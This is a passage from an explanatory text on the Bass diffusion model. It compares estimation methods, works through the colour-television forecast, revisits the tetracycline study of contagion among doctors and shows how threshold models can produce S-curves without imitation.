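For p = 0.03, q = 0.38 and m = 1,000, sales peak after ln(12.67)/0.41 = 6.2 years, at 1,000 × 0.1681/1.52, or about 111 a year. By then, 46 per cent of the eventual buyers have bought.

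| Year | Sales in the year | Buyers by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 49 | 85 |
| 4 | 83 | 233 |
| 6 | 108 | 439 |
| 7 | 110 | 549 |
| 8 | 103 | 652 |
| 10 | 72 | 813 |
| 12 | 41 | 909 |
| 15 | 14 | 972 |

Bass called the people who decide for themselves innovators and those who follow earlier buyers imitators. Innovators in this sense include later buyers as well as the first, because the constant p keeps producing sales as long as anyone has yet to buy. Liu (2002), in *Statistical Model for the Diffusion of Innovation and Its Applications*, gives the average time to purchase as ln((p + q)/p)/q, which is 6.9 years in the example. Multiplying this by p gives the share of first purchases that come from the constant part of the hazard rate, about 21 per cent. The names are an interpretation, though, since q only measures how the hazard rate rises with F.

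*Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* shows that a higher q brings the peak forward only when q is more than about 3.6 times p. Below that ratio, a higher q mainly lifts later sales and delays the peak.

### Bass's regression

If N is the number of households that have bought, F is N/m, and the formula for sales multiplies out to

sales = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

Sales are therefore a quadratic function of cumulative sales. Bass regressed each year's sales on the cumulative total at the end of the previous year and on its square, by ordinary least squares. This gives three coefficients:

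a = pm, b = q − p, c = −q/m

Since b = −cm − a/m, the market potential m is the positive solution of cm² + bm + a = 0. Then p = a/m and q = −cm. In the example, a is 30, b is 0.35 and c is −0.00038, and the square root of b² − 4ac is 0.41, so m = (0.35 + 0.41)/0.00076 = 1,000. The regression therefore gives an estimate of the ceiling, which Griliches had to choose by eye. The method also needs no launch date, because time does not appear in the equation.

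The table lists Bass's estimates for the eleven durables. The refrigerator data run from 1920 to 1940, and the other series start after the Second World War and end in 1960 or 1961. The calculated peaks come from the formulas above. Peak times are in years from the start of each series, and m and peak sales are in millions.

| Product | p | q | m | Calculated peak | Recorded peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
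| Refrigerators | 0.003 | 0.22 | 40.0 | year 20, 2.2 | none by 1940 |
| Home freezers | 0.018 | 0.17 | 22.0 | year 12, 1.1 | year 13, 1.2 |
| Black-and-white television | 0.028 | 0.25 | 96.7 | year 8, 7.5 | year 7, 7.8 |
| Water softeners | 0.018 | 0.30 | 5.8 | year 9, 0.5 | year 9, 0.5 |
| Room air conditioners | 0.010 | 0.42 | 16.9 | year 9, 1.9 | year 7, 1.7 |
| Clothes dryers | 0.017 | 0.36 | 15.1 | year 8, 1.5 | year 7, 1.5 |
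| Power lawnmowers | 0.009 | 0.34 | 44.8 | year 10, 4.0 | year 11, 4.2 |
| Electric bed coverings | 0.006 | 0.24 | 76.6 | year 15, 4.9 | year 14, 4.5 |
| Automatic coffee makers | 0.017 | 0.30 | 58.8 | year 9, 5.0 | year 10, 4.9 |
| Steam irons | 0.029 | 0.33 | 55.7 | year 7, 5.4 | year 7, 5.9 |
| Record players | 0.025 | 0.65 | 21.9 | year 5, 3.9 | year 5, 3.7 |

The ten calculated peaks that can be checked fall within two years of the recorded ones, and their heights are correct to within about 10%. The model describes the data well with three parameters per product, but these results are not forecasts, because the data used in each regression already included the peak.

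The estimates of the ceiling, m, are harder to believe. The estimate for black-and-white television is 96.7 million sets, but the United States had only about 53 million households in 1960. Many of these sets must have been second sets or replacements, so m cannot be the number of households that adopt. The estimate for room air conditioners is doubtful because their 1950s sales peak was temporary. By 1970 Americans were buying them at about three times that peak rate, partly as replacements and for second rooms.

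### The colour television forecast

Colour television sets went on sale in 1954 but took more than ten years to sell in significant numbers, according to Reitan's *Early Color Television Receiver Production*. Then sales took off, and the industry expected them to keep climbing. In *The Color Television Industry* (1966), the analyst Ward projected sales of 6.5 to 7 million sets for 1967 and thought that smaller and cheaper models could raise the volume further. *Time* reported in 1967 that manufacturers had counted on selling more than 7 million sets that year but had just cut their estimates by a million.

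Bass forecast that sales would peak in 1968 at about 6.7 million sets. The article appeared in January 1969, but he had made the forecast about two years earlier. Recorded sales were about 6.2 million in 1968, almost the same in 1969 and about 5.3 million in 1970. Bass had the year of the peak right but overestimated its sales by about 8 per cent. In September 1968 the trade magazine Mart (1968) forecast 6 million for the year, about 3 per cent too low, but most of the year's sales had been made by then.

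We can check how much of this success came from the model with a small calculation. Estimating three parameters requires at least three yearly totals. Sales of 0.7, 1.35 and 2.5 million sets in 1963, 1964 and 1965, close to the figures of the time, determine a, b and c exactly and give p = 0.027, q = 0.98 and m = 26 million. Feeding each year's result back into the equation produces the forecast below, in millions of sets.

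| Year | Calculated from 1963–65 | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| 1967 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| 1968 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| 1969 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 1970 | 0.7 | 5.3 |

The model puts the peak in the right year and comes within half a million sets of actual peak sales. After that it fails badly, because its ceiling of 26 million is less than half of the 54.9 million American homes that had television in 1967. Total purchases passed that ceiling before the end of 1969. Replacements do not explain the gap, since the manufacturer GTE Sylvania estimated that they made up only about 15 per cent of the colour sets sold around 1970. Sales rose again to about 7 million in 1971 and 10 million in 1973, so the 1968 peak was only the top of a first wave.

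The method is also very sensitive to the sales figures. Time put 1965 sales at 2.7 million sets, 8 per cent more than the 2.5 million used in the calculation. With Time's figure, c becomes positive and the two solutions for m are −0.8 and −25 million, so the method gives no forecast instead of an excellent one.

The ten slow years Reitan describes raise another doubt. With p = 0.027 and q = 0.98, a product peaks less than four years after launch, so the curve fits colour television only if time is counted from about 1963. The regression does not reveal this because it does not use the launch date. Price is one likely reason for the slow start. Time magazine considered the high cost of colour the biggest reason for the disappointing sales of 1967, and Philco-Ford, which offered a set for 299 dollars, sold 65 per cent more in the first half of that year than in the same months of 1966.

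### What is wrong with the regression

The impossible ceilings for colour television come from a general weakness of the regression, which has to separate the effect of N from the effect of N² even though the two move together. In the worked example, their correlation over fifteen years is 0.97. With few data points, small errors in the sales figures can shift much of the effect from one to the other and change the sign of c. Liu lists this first among three shortcomings of the method.

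Another is that the regression replaces continuous time with yearly steps. It explains a whole year's sales by the number of owners at the start of the year, although owners who buy in January can already influence buyers in June. The worked example can be used to see what this does, because its true parameters are known and its sales contain no random error. Applying Bass's regression to the fifteen yearly sales figures gives

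- p = 0.041 instead of 0.03
- q = 0.356 instead of 0.38
- m = 985 instead of 1,000

and puts the peak at 5.5 years instead of 6.2. The ceiling is nearly right but p is a third too high. More data would not remove the error, since there is no noise here to average out. Shorter periods would reduce it. Early critics of the regression found the same direction of bias in real data: Langrené and colleagues report that Dan Horsky and Leonard Simon pointed out in 1983 that it tends to underestimate q.

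The third shortcoming concerns precision. The regression supplies standard errors for a, b and c, but p, q and m are nonlinear combinations of them, so their standard errors do not follow directly. *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* fits 35 quarters of iPhone sales and finds a = 3.7 million phones with a standard error of 2.2 million. Since p is a/m, it must be very uncertain too, but the output does not show by how much. (The fit also gives a ceiling of 2,084 million phones and a peak in the 36th quarter, one quarter after the data end. Many of these phones replaced earlier ones, so the ceiling is again not a number of users.)

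### Maximum likelihood and nonlinear least squares

Using the closed-form curve avoids the problem with yearly steps, because F(t) − F(t − 1) is the exact share of buyers who buy during year t, however the rate of buying changes within the year. Schmittlein and Mahajan (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance*, treated this share as the probability that a given household buys in year t. Their method maximizes the likelihood of the whole sales record, which is the product of these probabilities, one for each buyer, and the probability that the remaining households have not yet bought.

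Schmittlein and Mahajan compared the method with ordinary least squares on eight product innovations and found that it fitted better and gave better forecasts one period ahead. The method also provides approximate standard errors and lets a forecaster calculate the survey size needed for a given accuracy.

Those standard errors are too small, however. The likelihood contains only sampling error, the chance variation that arises when many households decide independently. If each of ten million households has a 10 per cent chance of buying this year, sales will be a million, give or take about a thousand. Real sales miss any smooth curve by much more, because of recessions, advertising campaigns, strikes and price cuts. For this reason Srinivasan and Mason (1986), in *Nonlinear Least Squares Estimation of New Product Diffusion Models*, kept the exact yearly shares but added a general error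 term ε:

sales in year t = m[F(t) − F(t − 1)] + ε

Fitting this equation to the worked example by nonlinear least squares recovers the example's parameters, 0.03, 0.38 and 1,000. The method fitted and forecast sales about as well as maximum likelihood, and its standard errors account for everything that makes sales deviate from the curve.

For some data, nonlinear least squares has no best-fitting curve, as Marković and Jukić show in *On parameter estimation in the Bass model by nonlinear least squares fitting*. This can happen if growth shows no sign of slowing, since a higher ceiling may then always fit slightly better. Fitting software will still give an answer, usually the point where it stopped searching.

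Dipak Jain and Ram Rao changed the equation again in 1990, in work on how prices affect sales of durables. Srinivasan and Mason's equation predicts this year's sales from the curve alone. Jain and Rao multiplied the number of households that have actually not bought yet by the chance that such a household buys this year:

sales in year t = [m − N(t − 1)] × [F(t) − F(t − 1)]/[1 − F(t − 1)] + ε

In the worked example, the model predicts that 439 households will have bought by the end of year 6. If 480 actually have, Srinivasan and Mason's equation still predicts 110 sales for year 7. Jain and Rao's equation predicts 102, because the extra early sales leave only 520 households that have yet to buy, each with a 19.6 per cent chance of buying that year.

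Liu fitted all these versions to the number of first-generation (vacuum-tube) IBM mainframes. The series is complete, so the fits show how far the methods differ when the ceiling is visible in the data. Standard errors are in brackets, and the peak times are calculated from p and q.

| Method | p | q | m | Peak (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bass's regression | 0.039 | 0.557 | 15,799 | 4.5 |
| Srinivasan and Mason | 0.015 (0.001) | 0.658 (0.018) | 15,682 (292) | 5.6 |
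| Jain and Rao | 0.016 (0.001) | 0.627 (0.017) | 15,858 (58) | 5.7 |
| Nonlinear, on cumulative totals | 0.015 (0.001) | 0.634 (0.014) | 15,861 (44) | 5.7 |

The three nonlinear methods nearly agree. Bass's regression gives a p two and a half times as large and a q about 15 per cent smaller, the same directions as in the worked example, and puts the peak more than a year earlier. All four estimated ceilings lie within about one per cent of each other, which reflects the data more than the methods. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, found that when a series stops early, the estimated ceiling often lies close to the last recorded total.

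The last row, which is fitted to cumulative totals instead of yearly sales, has the smallest standard error for m (44 machines) but deserves the least trust. Each total contains the errors of all earlier years, so an error in the third year also shifts the fourth, fifth and sixth points. The fit treats these points as independent observations. Liu expects fitting yearly sales to be more accurate, but Langrené and colleagues write the nonlinear method in its cumulative form, so anyone comparing published estimates has to check which version was used.

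### Errors that last more than a year

Even with yearly sales, the errors of neighbouring years are probably related, as they are in the market shares of the Fisher–Pry model. Boswijk and Franses (2005), in *On the Econometrics of the Bass Diffusion Model*, therefore treated the Bass curve as a path from which sales stray for a while and to which they then return. In practice this adds last year's sales to Bass's regression:

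sales in year t = a + bN + cN² + d × (sales in year t − 1) + ε

Boswijk and Franses also let the size of the errors vary, reasoning that the cumulative total must be most predictable near launch, when hardly anyone has bought, and near the ceiling, when nearly everyone has.

They show theoretically that estimates of p, q and m divided by their standard errors do not follow the usual t-distribution, so the usual significance tests are not valid, which is a problem for most earlier work. In simulations, the methods of Bass and of Srinivasan and Mason seriously overstated the precision of their estimates, and some parameters were also substantially biased. Twelve series on compact discs showed the same bias, and the new model forecast them better. The standard errors in the IBM table are therefore probably too small.

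Franses (2003), in *On the Bass diffusion theory, empirical models and out-of-sample forecasting*, tested the methods on twelve other series, three of them durables that appear above. He left out the last two observations of each series, fitted the models to the rest and forecast the two missing values. The table shows squared errors, so an entry four times as large means a forecast error twice as large.

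| Product and horizon | Bass's regression | Boswijk and Franses | Srinivasan and Mason | Same, with lasting errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioners, one step | 0.720 | 0.650 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| Clothes dryers, one step | 0.271 | 0.225 | 0.214 | 0.156 |
| Colour television, one step | 1.566 | 0.281 | 1.462 | 0.972 |
| Air conditioners, two steps | 0.163 | 0.152 | 0.141 | 0.180 |
| Clothes dryers, two steps | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.043 | 0.065 |
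| Colour television, two steps | 5.658 | 2.147 | 6.956 | 4.614 |

Adding last year's sales cut the one-step-ahead forecast error for colour television by more than half. One step ahead, the median improvement over Bass's regression across all twelve series was 27 per cent for the Boswijk and Franses model and 14 per cent for Srinivasan and Mason's. The order reversed two steps ahead, where Bass's regression had the best average rank and Srinivasan and Mason's method had a median squared error 59 per cent larger than Bass's.

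Bass's regression can forecast best despite its known faults because a forecaster does not need p, q and m separately. A biased p does little harm over a year or two if the three coefficients together still describe the data. The regression also starts each forecast from the actual cumulative total, whereas Srinivasan and Mason's method continues from the total on its fitted curve.

The test is also small. Each entry in the table is a single forecast error, and for air conditioners and dryers every method was more accurate two steps ahead than one step ahead, which can only be luck. Franses also showed that Bass's regression gives biased forecasts beyond the first step, because it squares a cumulative total that is uncertain. He corrected for this by averaging 10,000 simulated futures, but the correction made almost no difference over only two steps.

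### Typical values of p and q

A company that has not yet launched its product has no sales data for these equations, but it can borrow p and q from similar products. A meta-analysis of 15 diffusion studies, which Liu cites, found averages of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, the values used in the worked example. Bass's eleven durables average 0.016 for p and 0.33 for q, with q ranging from 0.17 for freezers to 0.65 for record players.

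Averages of this kind give only a rough estimate of when sales will peak. With q at 0.38, the peak comes after 6.2 years if p is 0.03, after 8 years if p is 0.016 and after more than 12 if p is 0.003, roughly the value for refrigerators. The first few buyers add little to total sales, but they affect when the rest begin to buy. Some of the variation in p is predictable. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that the longer a durable's incubation time, from development to market launch, the lower its p and the later its peak. Using incubation time improved forecasts early in the life cycle.

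Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn warn in *The Bass Model* that analogies suffer from a success bias, because published values of p and q, like the cases studied by Mansfield and by Fisher and Pry, come mostly from products that succeeded. A forecaster who borrows these values is assuming that the new product will succeed, and should adjust the forecast for the probability that it won't. Choosing the analogue also takes judgement. A forecaster who used black-and-white television, with its q of 0.25, as the analogue for colour television would not have predicted how fast colour sales rose in 1966.

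### Why the curve fits without prices

The Bass equation contains no price and no advertising, although both obviously affect sales. Bass and two colleagues, Trichy Krishnan and Dipak Jain, explained 25 years later why leaving them out does so little damage. Bass, Krishnan and Jain (1994), in *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables*, multiplied the hazard rate by a factor x(t) for current marketing effort:

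(dF/dt)/(1 − F) = (p + qF) x(t)

This is the generalised Bass model. As Lilien and colleagues write it, the factor depends on yearly changes:

x(t) = 1 + α × (relative change in price) + β × (relative increase in advertising)

Here α is negative, so a price cut raises x. A fall in advertising counts as zero.

Suppose that α is −2, the price falls by 10 per cent every year and advertising stays the same. Then x is 1 + (−2)(−0.1) = 1.2 in every year. If the true p and q are 0.025 and 0.30, the hazard rate is 1.2 × (0.025 + 0.30F), or 0.03 + 0.36F. This is an ordinary Bass model with slightly larger coefficients. It fits exactly as well as the generalised model, so nobody could tell from the sales data that falling prices produced a sixth of the hazard rate. Prices of new durables often do fall by a fairly steady percentage as production grows, which is why the plain model usually works. Boswijk,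 Fok and Franses (2006) make the more general point in *A new multivariate product growth model* that the basic model fits about equally well without a variable that moves closely with time.

Bass, Krishnan and Jain tested the generalised model on room air conditioners, colour television sets and clothes dryers, and found support for it in comparison with other ways of including price and advertising. It is most useful when the price path is uneven, as with the price cuts on colour sets in 1967. It also shows that an estimated q can depend on the price path. In the example, the value 0.36 holds only while the price keeps falling by 10 per cent a year. If the price stops falling, x drops to 1 and the hazard rate immediately falls by a sixth, although a forecaster relying on the fitted curve would expect it to keep rising.

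In the generalised model, the factor x(t) speeds up or slows down movement along the same curve, so a price cut brings purchases forward but leaves the ceiling m unchanged. That may be reasonable for steam irons, but it is less so for a product that many households cannot afford at first, because a lower price should then raise the number that ever buy. The ceilings of hybrid corn, for example, rose as seed became cheaper and better. Lilien and colleagues mention extensions in which m depends on price or population growth, but these need a longer record or more assumptions to estimate.

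### Estimation today

Nonlinear least squares has become the usual way to fit the Bass model, according to the 2026 survey by Langrené and colleagues. Ordinary least squares is still used for a quick first look, and maximum likelihood is popular when the model includes other variables, such as price or advertising. Newer methods mostly address scarce data or the search for the best fit.

Bayesian estimation starts from a probability distribution for p and q, based on similar products or expert opinion, and updates it with each new sales figure. Vijay Mahajan and colleagues introduced it to diffusion research in 1984. When there are only a few observations, the starting distribution largely determines the result, so the method is then a more careful way of using averages from similar products. The starting distribution has less influence as the sales series gets longer.

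The Kalman filter, an engineering method for tracking a moving target through noisy signals, lets p, q and m change over time. It predicts next year's sales, compares the prediction with the recorded figure and corrects all three parameters in proportion to how reliable the figure is. The Bass equation multiplies the parameters by one another, so forecasters usually need the extended version of the filter, which replaces the curve with a straight line around the current estimate. The filter could have raised the ceiling for colour television as the 1969 and 1970 sales came in, but it could not have predicted in 1966 that the ceiling would need raising.

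Nonlinear least squares improves its first guess step by step, so it can also stop at a fit that is better than its neighbours but not the best one. Genetic algorithms and simulated annealing address this problem. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of guesses, combines the better ones and changes some at random. Simulated annealing follows a single guess and sometimes accepts a worse one, but less often as the search goes on. Langrené and colleagues report good results when a genetic algorithm supplies the starting point for nonlinear least squares.

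Some researchers have also made the model random. Shun-Chen Niu published a version in 2002 in which each purchase is a chance event whose probability depends on the number of earlier buyers, as in Mansfield's stochastic model. The larger the market, the closer the adoption path gets to the smooth Bass curve. Gloria Guarnera and colleagues added a term for people who stop using the product, which matters for subscription services but hardly for the durables Bass studied.

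Lilien and colleagues advise a simpler method, in which forecasters obtain m from outside the sales record, for instance from a survey of purchase intentions, and estimate only p and q from sales. With m fixed, a single sales figure can no longer change the result from 26 million sets to a negative number. For colour television, a ceiling close to the 54.9 million homes that already had a television would have been an obvious choice, and better than any estimate from the early sales.

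## Tetracycline among Illinois doctors: does an S-curve show imitation?

Bass called q the coefficient of imitation, and Mansfield assumed that firms learned about a new technique from its users, but neither had data on who had influenced whom. The sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel had collected such data in the mid-1950s by tracing how doctors in four Illinois cities began to prescribe tetracycline, a new antibiotic, and asking them which colleagues they talked to. Their book *Medical Innovation* (1966) became the standard evidence that new products spread by contagion, meaning that people adopt a product because they talk to or observe earlier adopters.

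### Doctors, pharmacies and friendships

The drug company Lederle launched the first tetracycline product in November 1953. The researchers interviewed 126 of the 148 general practitioners, internists and paediatricians in Peoria, Bloomington, Quincy and Galesburg, plus four specialists who in practice were general practitioners. Each doctor named the colleagues he turned to for advice about treatment, those he discussed cases with, and his friends. About half of the advisers and discussion partners were outside this group, so interviewers visited another 98 doctors.

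The adoption dates came from pharmacy records. Roughly once a month for 16 months, the researchers went through three days of prescriptions, and they dated each doctor's adoption by his first tetracycline prescription in these samples. They found prescriptions by 125 doctors, 16 of whom had none for tetracycline. Burt, who recovered the data from water-damaged punch cards, considers these records much more reliable than doctors' memories (*Social Contagion and Innovation*, 1987).

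Because the records cover only three days a month, a doctor who prescribes tetracycline on one working day in ten has only a 27 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³) of appearing in any one sample. Some adoptions are therefore dated too late in the records, especially those of doctors who prescribed little. A doctor with many patients would look like an earlier adopter than others who started at the same time, and such doctors are probably also better known to their colleagues.

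### Faster adoption among well-connected doctors

The doctors whom many colleagues had named adopted earliest. Katz (2022), looking back on the study, adds that pairs of doctors who knew each other adopted closer together in time than chance would predict. Adoption among doctors whom colleagues had named as friends took off after a tipping point, as an epidemic does.

If doctors decide independently, adoption is fastest at the start, whereas contagion makes it start slowly. Burt fitted the Bass model, which combines both processes, to the monthly adoptions by nonlinear least squares. The table's last column shows the share of adoptions that the constant part of the hazard rate would produce, calculated from p and q.

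| Doctors | p (per month) | q (per month) | Adoptions due to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 125 | 0.081 | 0.207 | 50% |
| Four or more colleagues named them | 0.061 | 0.409 | 30% |
| Nobody named them | 0.057 | 0.102 | 57% |

The estimate of q for the isolated doctors is smaller than its standard error. This is what one would expect if well-connected doctors influenced one another and isolated doctors decided alone.

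Burt nevertheless concluded that contagion was not the main force. Across all doctors, adoption was quick from the first months and then slowed. He also calculated the curve that would have resulted if every doctor had adopted when his advisers and discussion partners did. That curve has a p of 0.013 and a q of 0.933, far from the real values.

Burt also found a flaw in the original evidence that colleagues influenced each other during the first five months. Coleman, Katz and Menzel had compared each doctor only with colleagues who had already adopted. A doctor who started in month 2 could be matched only with colleagues who had started in months 1 and 2, so their dates looked close whatever the other colleagues did later. When Burt applied the same rule, the adoption dates of 12 early adopters had a correlation of 0.56 with their colleagues' dates. When he included all 41 early adopters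 and all their colleagues, the correlation was 0.03.

Burt still found evidence of another kind of contagion. Doctors with similar ties to the same third parties could easily replace one another, and Burt expected such rivals to watch each other closely even if they never spoke. A doctor delayed prescribing tetracycline by a little more than half a month for every month his rivals delayed. The dates when his advisers and discussion partners started prescribing it had almost no effect.

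### Adding the advertising

None of these analyses included the drug companies, which is odd because the project began as a study of whether Pfizer should keep advertising in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Coleman later said that he never saw the four cities.

*Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) first considers what doctors knew about the drug. Tetracycline closely resembled antibiotics they already used, had fewer side effects and cost patients the same, and a doctor could see within days whether it worked, so colleagues had little uncertainty to resolve. Lederle also budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the country in the first year and sent salesmen to visit them. In the original interviews, 52 per cent of the adopters asked about their sources had first heard of the drug from a salesman and 10 per cent from a colleague. But colleagues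 were the most frequently mentioned last source before adoption, at 28 per cent.

Van den Bulte and Lilien then re-estimated the effect of contagion with a hazard model. For each doctor who had not yet adopted, it relates the log-odds of adopting in a given month to a sum of variables: his age, hospital position, attitude to science and number of journals, a dummy for the summer, and his exposure to colleagues who had already adopted. Exposure runs from 0, when none of the relevant colleagues have adopted, to 1, when all have. Their data covered 121 doctors over 17 months, during which 105 adopted.

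They measured advertising by counting pages in three medical journals, separately for Lederle and for its competitors. Since an advertisement can work for some time after it appears, they used a stock that loses a quarter of its value each month:

stock this month = pages this month + 0.75 × stock last month

Ten pages in January therefore count as 7.5 in February and 5.6 in March. The table below gives the estimated odds of adopting in a given month at full exposure, relative to no exposure. Burt's version of each exposure measure uses different weights and includes specialists, whose adoption dates he had to estimate.

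| Exposure to | Without advertising | With advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers and discussion partners | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| The same, Burt's version | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Rivals in a similar position | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| The same, Burt's version | 2.2 | 1.0 |

All four contagion effects are statistically significant in models that omit advertising, although the first only at the 10 per cent level, and none is significant once advertising is included. A model with advertising and no contagion fits about as well as the models with both. Lederle's advertising has a large effect in every model that includes it. In the model without contagion, the stock of advertising at its highest level multiplies the odds of adoption by 3.5.

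The new estimates remove the earlier evidence for contagion, but they don't rule contagion out. Burt's measure of exposure to advisers still gives an odds ratio of 1.7, and a sample of 121 doctors is too small to distinguish that from 1. Van den Bulte and Lilien themselves point out that a model that doesn't separate hearing of a drug from judging it could miss a moderate influence of colleagues at the final stage of the decision.

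The advertising result is also weak, because the advertising stock is the same for every doctor in a given month and its correlation with the four exposure measures is between 0.68 and 0.80. Any other influence that grew over the same months, such as favourable journal articles, could have produced much the same coefficient. This objection does not affect the finding that, within a single month, doctors with more adopters among their colleagues were not clearly more likely to adopt. Peter Marsden and Joel Podolny had reached a similar result in 1990 with a model that lets the hazard rate differ freely from month to month. That finding is still disputed, because a later analysis that gave each city and month its own baseline found a significant network effect and rejected the conclusion about advertising.

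### An S-curve without imitation

Advertising is one alternative to contagion. Another is that buyers differ, as in the threshold model that David first developed for the mechanical reaper on Midwestern grain farms.

Suppose that a machine costs C dollars a year, whatever the size of the farm, and saves w dollars in wages per acre. It pays on any farm larger than

S* = C/w

acres. If C is 120 and w is 3, the threshold S* is 40 acres. If wages rise so that w is 4, the threshold falls to 30 acres, and every farm between 30 and 40 acres now has a reason to buy. The share of adopters at any date is the share of farms above the threshold. Most farms are of roughly average size and few are very large or very small, so a steadily falling threshold passes a few farms at first, then many, then few again.

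David recalls that he did not think it realistic to assume every farmer knew all about the machine. He made the assumption to show that adoption can take decades without ignorance or caution.

The same reasoning applies to households, with income in place of farm size. In another hypothetical town, each household buys a dishwasher as soon as the price is no more than 2 per cent of its yearly income. Incomes are normally distributed, with a mean of 50,000 dollars and a standard deviation of 10,000. The price starts at 1,600 dollars and falls by 100 dollars a year. In year 4 it is 1,200 dollars, so a household needs an income of at least 60,000 dollars, one standard deviation above the mean, and 15.9 per cent of households earn that much.

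| Year | Price (dollars) | Income needed (dollars) | Households with a dishwasher | Logistic curve, k = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 80,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 1,400 | 70,000 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 1,200 | 60,000 | 15.9% | 15.4% |
| 6 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 800 | 40,000 | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| 10 | 600 | 30,000 | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| 12 | 400 | 20,000 | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The two curves are never more than one percentage point apart. An analyst who fitted the logistic would conclude that each owner brings in 0.85 buyers a year at the start, although households in this town do not influence each other.

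Van den Bulte and Lilien state that if the price falls in a straight line and reservation prices (the most each person would pay) are normally distributed, the diffusion curve is the cumulative normal curve, which Griliches had found almost indistinguishable from the logistic. If reservation prices followed a logistic distribution, the curve would be exactly logistic. Sales data, however accurate, could then never distinguish imitation from falling prices.

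If income differences shape real diffusion curves, the curves should vary with income inequality. Van den Bulte and Stefan Stremersch tested this in 2004 with a meta-analysis of Bass estimates for consumer durables in different countries. They found that the ratio q/p, which rises as the S-shape becomes more pronounced, tended to be higher where incomes were more unequal. So q, the "coefficient of imitation", probably partly reflects income differences. The comparison does not rule out contagion, since unequal countries can also differ in how strongly people influence one another.

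### How to tell the causes apart

In some cases, the shape of the curve helps show whether adopters are imitating one another. *Medical Innovation* used it to compare doctors, and *Modeling Diffusion of Many Innovations via Multilevel Diffusion Curves* (2024) applies it to bribery in American radio. Stations normally copy one another, so the number playing a new song follows an S-curve. If a record company pays many stations at once, the curve is steepest at the start and then flattens. The study covers 534 pop singles and checks the method against songs with a documented history of such payments. The test works here because the alternative to imitation is a sudden push from outside. It could not distinguish imitation from a slowly falling adoption threshold, which also produces an S-curve.

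The threshold curve and the logistic differ at the beginning. The log-odds of a logistic rise by the same amount every year, while those of the threshold curve in the dishwasher example rise by 1.5 in the first year but only 0.8 in the sixth. But the difference is largest while fewer than 1% of households have a dishwasher, when counts are least reliable. A different distribution of incomes would also change the early slope.

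Individual adoption dates combined with network data are more informative than the S-curve alone, because they allow comparisons between doctors within the same month. If two doctors face the same price and national advertising, those factors cannot explain why the one with more adopters among his colleagues is more likely to adopt. Imitation is still not the only possible explanation. Friends often resemble each other, so two doctors who both follow research closely may become friends and adopt early without either influencing the other. A salesman may also visit both in the same week.

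Iyengar and colleagues (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, combined doctors' adoption dates for a new prescription drug with their discussion and referral networks and with records of sales calls on each doctor. Van den Bulte and Lilien had not been able to find such sales records for tetracycline. Iyengar's team still found contagion through the network after accounting for marketing. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* also reports effects of both marketing and contagion, among doctors in Manhattan, but contagion amplified the effect of marketing by only about 11 per cent.

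The cleanest way to test for imitation is randomised seeding. A company gives a product to people chosen by lottery, then compares their friends with the friends of people who lost. Friends may still resemble each other, but the lottery makes the two groups of friends alike on average, so a later difference in adoption can be attributed to the seeding. The experiment has to run while the product is spreading, so it can't be done for tetracycline now.

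When researchers cannot assign colleagues by lottery, they can sometimes study job changes instead. Barrenho, Gautier and colleagues (2025), in *Innovation Diffusion Among Coworkers*, used 15 years of data on surgeons in the English National Health Service who were taking up keyhole surgery for cancer. A surgeon who moves to another hospital gets new colleagues but keeps the same training and temperament, so a change in behaviour after the move is more likely to come from the colleagues. Raising a surgeon's peer connections by one standard deviation increased take-up of the technique by 16 per cent. Colleagues' adoption had more effect on less experienced surgeons, and some influential individuals slowed the spread.

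This is much better evidence of contagion than an S-curve, but the estimate would be too high if surgeons who already wanted to learn keyhole surgery chose to move to hospitals where many colleagues practised it. The 16 per cent figure also doesn't measure how much of the national curve came from contagion, because training, equipment and guidelines changed over the same 15 years.

### Forecasting when the cause is unknown

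A forecaster with only yearly totals cannot tell which explanation is right. This hardly matters while the price keeps falling at the same rate, because both models predict nearly the same sales, but their forecasts diverge once something changes.

In the dishwasher example, suppose the price stops falling in year 6, at 1,000 dollars. In the threshold model, sales then stop too, and half the households never buy. The contagion model, fitted to the same six years, predicts that 85 per cent of households will have bought by year 8 and 97 per cent by year 10.

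The choice of model also matters to a manufacturer. If it gives free dishwashers to 5 per cent of households in year 2, the contagion model predicts that the new owners will persuade others, and the rest of the curve will come about 14 months earlier. In the threshold model, the gift affects only the households that receive it, and the manufacturer loses sales to those that would have bought a dishwasher anyway.

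A company that attributes an S-curve to word of mouth may stop advertising once sales have taken off. Van den Bulte and Lilien's estimates imply that if Lederle had done so when its advertising stock was at its highest, the monthly odds of adoption among doctors who had not yet adopted would have fallen by nearly two thirds within six months.

In the threshold model, the ceiling depends on where the price settles. If the price of a dishwasher settles at 900 dollars, 69 per cent of households eventually buy one, and at 700 dollars, 93 per cent do. Sales up to year 6 are identical in both cases, so the forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from production costs and household incomes.

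## Amazon products, influenza and simulated markets: how early the ceiling can be estimated

In the threshold model, a seller cannot learn the ceiling from early sales because the ceiling depends on the eventual price. But the ceiling can be just as hard to find when nothing changes and adoption follows an exact logistic curve. Suppose two products start out growing at 50 per cent a year, but one will level off at 100 users and the other at 300. When each has 5 users, the product with the lower ceiling is growing at 0.5 × (1 − 5/100), or 47.5 per cent a year, and the other at 0.5 × (1 − 5/300), or 49.2 per cent. The growth rates differ by less than two percentage points, although one ceiling is three times the other.

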